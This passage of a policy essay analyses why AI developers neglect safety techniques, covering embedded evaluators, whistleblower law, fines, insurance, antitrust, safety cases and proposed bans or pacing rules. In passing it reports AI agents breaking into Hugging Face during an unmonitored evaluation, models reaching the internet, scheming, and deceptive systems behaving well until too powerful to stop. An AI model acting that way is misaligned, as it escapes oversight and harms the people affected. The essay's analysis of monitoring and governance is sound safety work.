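Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners stationed inside banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff have only the powers Anthropic has agreed to give them. They can report that a monitor is off, but they can't order anyone to switch it on. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argues that outside testers won't change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and a clear division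 of responsibility. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The act would stop developers from simply ending the arrangement, but it would reduce harm much more if it also required them to act when a check failed.

### Staff who report lapses

Employees often know about a missing safeguard before any evaluator does. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

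The definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice that a monitor is off may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

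A dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of what staff may tell an evaluator. In October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

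The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public statements don't show who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and an employee can mishandle them while trying to do good. But whichever account is correct, the dispute points to a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues. It doesn't list evaluators such as METR, who depend on staff to tell them where to look. Staff who are unsure what they may say have good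 reason to keep quiet.

### Fines and insurance

Penalties make the developer bear more of the harm, but the current ones are small. In the earlier examples, a developer gains $4 million a year by leaving a monitor off. If it has promised in its framework to run the monitor, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, the maximum fine for one violation would leave it $3 million ahead. The state would have to prove five violations to make neglect unprofitable, or charge nine if it had only an even chance of proving each one. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, so three violations would be enough. The developer might also lose customers after a public finding, which could matter more than the fine.

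California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do little for victims. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on older laws.

Insurance could make a developer bear more of the cost of harms too large for it to cover alone. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer's safeguards, charge less if they are running, and refuse claims if the developer broke the terms. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.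 Insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because neither the market nor the threat of bankruptcy gives a company enough reason to prevent them. It has much less potential to help with minor accidents and faulty products.

In the earlier example, a company worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe, but this would save the company only $0.25 billion a year in expected losses. If the law required $2 trillion of insurance cover, and the premium equaled the insurer's expected payout, the precaution would also cut the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. The total saving of $1.25 billion would then exceed the precaution's cost. However, the cover would have to exceed $1.5 trillion for the precaution to be worth buying, and few if any insurers could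 be relied on to pay that much. The insurer would also have to know whether the precaution was in use before it could offer a lower premium.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to buy insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through a specialised insurer that they would ideally own together. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it owns alone, because that would leave the risk inside the company. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, although that company didn't fund the research.

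The main difficulty with insuring against AI catastrophes is that there is no record of past ones from which to calculate a premium. The paper also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. A single specialised insurer would have less reason to undercharge, but if the largest developers owned it, they could be lenient with themselves.

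### Making every competitor pay

A safeguard that delays a developer by a month puts it at much less of a disadvantage if its competitors wait a month too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Such tools matter because a company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

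In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and in November he set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. His proposals would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Unlike SB 53, these proposals would let someone outside the company stop a training run, but none had become law by December.

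The companies have also considered regulating themselves. Rubio-Licht reports that in September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea in an essay, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested that competitors, including some Chinese companies, should test each other's models. Self-regulation can work, but Olson notes that it has a mixed record in technology.

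Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from jointly raising prices or limiting supply. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Agreements to share test methods or incident reports would usually fall into the second group. A joint pause is riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

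Many safety agreements might survive in court, but fear of a legal challenge can be enough to prevent them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may be one reason for this limit. The legal position became less clear in December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

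Felstead proposes new guidelines with explicit protection for safety research. Congress could also amend a law that already shields joint research from the harshest antitrust penalties but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would let companies agree to a restriction if it were linked to a demonstrated danger, limited in time and subject to review. Without these conditions, companies could call any profitable delay a safety measure.

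Legislation like Amodei's would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. But it would not bind developers in other countries, and Olson reports that few people expect China to join a voluntary slowdown.

### Do such rules protect the largest firms?

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, believes Amodei is sincere but says the proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. Businesses that use cheap, often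 Chinese, models with downloadable weights fear that new rules would restrict those models.

The objection has some force because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If an audit and a reporting team cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 3.3% for one that takes in $600 million. California and New York reduce this problem by applying most of their requirements only above $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model, which should cost little.

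Waiting periods could preserve a lead without increasing it. Suppose one company reaches a dangerous level of capability 60 days before another, and each must wait 90 days after reaching it. The leader is still 60 days ahead after both have waited. A licensing requirement would be more worrying, since a company with friends in government might get a licence sooner, and existing developers might help write the tests for it.

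Exempting small companies protects competition, but it can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company can train a powerful model before it earns much money. A fairer rule would base the required safeguards on what a model can do and lower the cost for smaller developers, for example by giving them free access to shared tests and monitoring tools.

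## How much reliance is warranted

According to premise 5, other people have good reason to rely on a technique only as far as the developer applies it. People who accept this might keep the technique but expect less of it, prefer techniques that developers will use, or demand proof that a technique is being used before relying on it. More radical critics think that safety techniques do harm by making stronger systems acceptable, or that developers should stop building stronger systems.

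### Keeping a technique but expecting less of it

A safeguard that covers only part of a developer's work still prevents some harm, so it is worth keeping. The simplest way to account for neglect is to multiply the safeguard's tested efficacy by its expected coverage and fidelity, and to count on no more than the resulting effectiveness.

That figure shows how much extra danger the safeguard can offset. Suppose a new system would do k times as much harm as an old one if both ran without safeguards, and the developer runs the new one only because it has a safeguard with effectiveness E. The new system then does k(1 − E) times as much harm as the old one did. Expected harm doesn't rise as long as

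**k ≤ 1/(1 − E)**

If the technique is 90% effective, the new system can be up to ten times as dangerous without increasing expected harm. At 65%, the monitor's figure in the earlier example, the limit is less than three times. If a developer accepts a tenfold increase in danger because the technique was 90% effective in tests, but it is only 65% effective in practice, expected harm rises to 3.5 times its previous level (10 × 0.35). This calculation leaves out the more capable system's benefits, which may justify some extra harm.

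Outsiders have to guess the discount. Before METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, few outsiders could have known that it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs. A good guess can also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a technique can become less effective before developers use it widely. If a monitor's coverage rose from 40% to 95% while its efficacy fell from 90% to 40%, the share of harm it prevented would rise only from 36% to 38%.

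Discounting also does little to change the developer's behaviour. A hospital that privately expects less of a safeguard protects itself, but this gives the developer no new reason to switch the safeguard on unless the hospital also refuses to buy the system.

### Choosing techniques that developers will use

Another response is to favour techniques that need few resources, are on by default and are easy for outsiders to check. Anyone can test a classifier on a public chatbot by sending it requests, but outsiders can't see a monitor on a training run. A default helps because someone has to decide to remove the safeguard. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now halts a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In June, its on-call staff had looked at an alert about misbehaving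 agents and let the run continue.

A weaker technique can easily prevent more harm than a stronger one. Suppose a thorough monitor stops 95% of the harm where it runs, and a basic filter stops 60%. Assume that both work as well in use as they did in tests, and that the danger is spread evenly over the system's activity.

| Technique | Efficacy | Coverage | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough monitor | 95% | 40% | 38% |
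| Basic filter | 60% | 95% | 57% |

Improving the monitor's accuracy would hardly help, because even a perfect monitor would prevent only 40% of the harm at the same coverage. Extending the existing monitor to 60% of activity would make it as effective as the filter. If a law or an outside evaluator pushed coverage above 60%, the monitor would prevent more harm than the filter.

The monitor can be the better choice even at 40% coverage if the developer runs it where the danger is greatest. It prevents more harm than the filter once the activity it covers accounts for more than 60% of the danger. If that activity accounts for 80%, the monitor prevents 76% of the harm. The monitor may also be better at stopping the worst acts. A filter can have a good average because it blocks thousands of minor offences, yet still miss the one attack that would be catastrophic.

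Developers can focus monitoring on the riskiest work only if they know where that work is. OpenAI tried to do this before August 2026, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation that the chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover.

A developer with enough money and staff can use both techniques. If their gaps and mistakes are independent, together they prevent about 73% of the harm (1 − 0.62 × 0.43). The choice between them matters most when a company will pay for only one, or when researchers must choose which to develop. Some AI safety researchers believe their field spends too much effort on methods that are too expensive for companies to adopt. Outsiders may also overestimate what a company will tolerate, because an employee who frankly described what it won't tolerate would make it look reckless.

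Following this advice too closely would mean recommending whatever developers were going to do anyway. Dung and Mai found that the cheap training methods in their comparison share almost all their weaknesses, so a company could adopt several and still have little protection against a failure that defeats them all. What companies will accept can also change. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring despite the computing power this required. If researchers had worked only on methods that companies would accept before the breach, OpenAI might have had no monitoring system to extend.

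### Asking for proof of use

A regulator or customer can refuse to rely on a technique until the developer shows that it is running. A natural place to show this is a safety case, which nuclear power and aviation already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety framework as a company's general policy and a safety case as an assessment of a particular system, which can explain how the company followed that policy. An outside auditor could review the safety case before a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

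Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls are strong enough to stop it from causing one.
- The system could cause a catastrophe but is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Neglecting controls seriously weakens a developer's claim that those controls keep a system safe, but it hardly affects a claim that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because such a system couldn't cause one even with its monitor off. As models become more capable, developers can less often claim that their systems are too weak, so their safety cases need better evidence about which controls are running.

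A good test result is evidence only of efficacy. The table lists the other evidence a safety case would need if it depended on a monitor or filter, along with lapses from 2026 that such evidence might have exposed.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor could check | Lapse it might have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: the technique works | Tests that played no part in training, on realistic cases | Anthropic's new monitor mistook a real environment for a simulation |
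| Coverage: it runs wherever the case assumes | A full list of places where the model runs, with records from each | Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on contractor platforms |
| Fidelity: staff run the tested version and act on its alerts | Settings, staffing records and surprise drills | OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue |

The case also has to estimate how much danger comes from activity the technique doesn't cover. A developer's claim that it monitors 95% of runs is weak evidence if the other 5% are hacking experiments.

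OpenAI has begun to move in this direction. Its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases during training cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misconduct, so these safety cases could include evidence about fidelity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

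A review shows only what was running at the time. One wrong setting switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers, and a developer could make the same mistake hours after passing a review. A safety case would therefore need records that update continuously and lapse if a safeguard stops. Evaluators working inside the company could check those records against its systems.

OpenAI also acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model might behave better because it is being inspected. Writing a safety case can distort judgement, too. A researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of views, worries that it puts people in the frame of mind of arguing that a model is safe. An auditor assigned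 to find the strongest case against the system could offset some of that bias.

### Would companies wait for a strong safety case?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. Such a case would show, in a way auditors can check, that the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, Greenblatt puts their chance of producing such a safety case at under 20%.

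One obstacle is security, because a thief could run a stolen model without its maker's safeguards. The company would therefore have to protect the weights against the best-resourced government hackers. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this within four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks that even unusually favourable evidence might only reduce the estimated chance of scheming to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction, so safeguards that cut the remaining risk tenfold would leave it slightly too high, at 0.3%. Greenblatt thinks there is a reasonable chance that companies could not achieve even a tenfold cut without an unacceptable burden.

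A company that couldn't make the case would, in principle, have to wait. Greenblatt expects the wait to last many years and leave the company uncompetitive, so the company would probably go ahead anyway. It might even have a respectable reason, since a relatively careful company could use its powerful systems to reduce the danger from others, and Greenblatt thinks such a company often shouldn't pause alone. But less careful companies will probably apply the same reasoning to themselves.

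The pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept some delay, but they don't refute this prediction. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted less than two weeks, far short of waiting years for proof. A less demanding target, such as a 5% risk, would be easier to meet, but Greenblatt expects that asking for cases that meet it would change what companies do relatively little, especially the less responsible ones.

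In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers what people could do with different amounts of political will. A fifth plan, E, describes what happens when there is almost none.

| Plan | Support for safety | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years of safety work and slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years of concentrated safety work |
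| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months of work on misalignment |
| D | A small team has little support from its company | Safety work with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Mainly attempts to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate a central point of the neglect argument, that the same technical knowledge can give very different levels of protection depending on how much of it people use. A method that needs years of careful checking might deserve considerable reliance under Plan A and almost none under Plan D.

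Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, which depend heavily on companies' leaders and staff. This is practical when political will is weak, but it could also help keep it weak. If outsiders ask only for what a small team can do with spare computing power, a company has less reason to offer more.

### Could working safeguards make disasters worse?

Discounting a technique assumes that using it does at least some good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question that assumption in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones without the chalk, but she may die if she gets it.

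Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
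4. Common Decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures, but the argument doesn't extend to all precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead surgeons to use ever more dangerous ones.

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of failing each year, and a failure in year t kills 10,000 × t people because the systems keep getting stronger. On average, the first failure comes in year 2 and kills 20,000 people. If a safeguard works as intended and cuts the yearly chance to 10%, the first failure comes in year 10 on average and kills 100,000 people, five times as many.

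Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject Certain Failure. It isn't enough for them to show that safeguards make disasters rarer, because that only delays the first one. In the example, the safeguard would need more than an 80% chance of preventing failure forever to bring the expected deaths from a first failure below 20,000. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles:

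- Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They call this bottlenecking.
- Near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. They call this the perfection barrier.
- Even if AI strengthens protection and danger equally, their balance will fluctuate, and a brief period in which danger is ahead could be disastrous.

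The neglect argument adds to the first obstacle, since a developer who leaves a monitor off is one of those fallible people. But all three obstacles make failure likely, not certain, and the conclusion weakens as the chance of lasting success rises.

Others challenge Getting Worse by replying that we can limit the damage from a failure, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary precautions, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, but warn that such measures can also change the timing of failures. For example, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average, although the average date is the same. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them,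 which makes Getting Worse harder to assess.

The most persuasive reply is to consider what happens after the first failure. In the example above, suppose developers change nothing after each disaster. Over the first ten years, AI would then kill an expected 275,000 people without the safeguard and 55,000 with it, even though the first disaster is worse with it. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply holism and treat it as a challenge to Comparison. It seems better understood as a challenge to Getting Worse, because holists accept that safeguards delay the first failure but deny that this delay makes the world worse overall.

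Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards could also hasten the final catastrophe by making AI look safe and attracting money to build stronger systems, though they admit that the overall effect is complicated. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether an early disaster would stop or redirect AI development. Preventing the disaster saves lives if developers would have continued regardless, but if it would have made them stop or change course, preventing it has the less obvious effect of letting them carry on.

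A technique that developers never use can't make the first failure worse unless people mistakenly believe it is in use. That mistake is the greater danger, because a developer or regulator might permit a stronger system on the grounds that it has a monitor, and the monitor might then be off. In the earlier calculation, expected harm rose 3.5-fold even though failure was not certain. This is a good reason for developers and regulators to be careful about what they permit because of a safeguard, but a poor reason to leave the safeguard off a system that is already running.

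### Stopping development

If outsiders can't tell whether safeguards are running, and each new model makes a lapse more dangerous, perhaps nobody should build stronger systems until that changes. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, considers several bans, from a ban on systems more powerful than today's to a ban on machine learning or even on programming. The narrowest would preserve the most benefits, but the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be unclear. Governments could enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips that large models need.

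The incentives to neglect or misuse a monitor would also undermine a ban. Each developer or country could gain a great deal from powerful AI while others bear much of the risk, and if it stopped alone, its rivals would go on creating risk. A developer would also give up far more under a ban than by using a monitor, so it would be more tempted to break the ban. However, a ban might be easier to verify. Inspectors can look for huge data centres or count chips, but they need a company's internal records to learn whether a monitor was on at a given time.

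Governments might overcome these incentives after a frightening accident. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that such an accident could convince people of the danger and make it obvious which capability to ban. It would have to be clearly AI's fault and hard to prevent with a small change. Neglect makes the second condition less likely to hold, because if the monitor was off, the natural response is to switch it on, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the companies preferred to talk about "pacing".

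Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object to letting accidents happen to build support for a ban. This would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. A deceptive system could also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no useful warning. They would rather draw on workers' anger to build support if AI quickly replaces many jobs, because unions could press for a ban in many countries at once. They accept that this, too, means allowing people to be harmed, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power. Dangerous systems might also arrive before the job losses.

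*Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about governments. It discusses AI 2040's proposal, also called Plan A, which depends on a deal between governments. The post suggests, with low confidence, that warning signs are roughly on course to frighten governments into such a deal. AI could eventually help enforce it, but would be weak at this in the beginning, when the parties would trust each other least.

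AI companies have proposed milder restraints. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a commitment by Amodei that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it to improve future models. The delay gives researchers some time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks is short, but a promise that demands little is easier to keep, and outside evaluators with access to the company's records could check whether it was kept.

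OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a stronger, shared rule that would limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, with the limits loosening as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the model. A shared rule would address OpenAI's complaint that a company loses ground to its rivals if it holds back alone. However, the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it. An agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can order a developer to stop.
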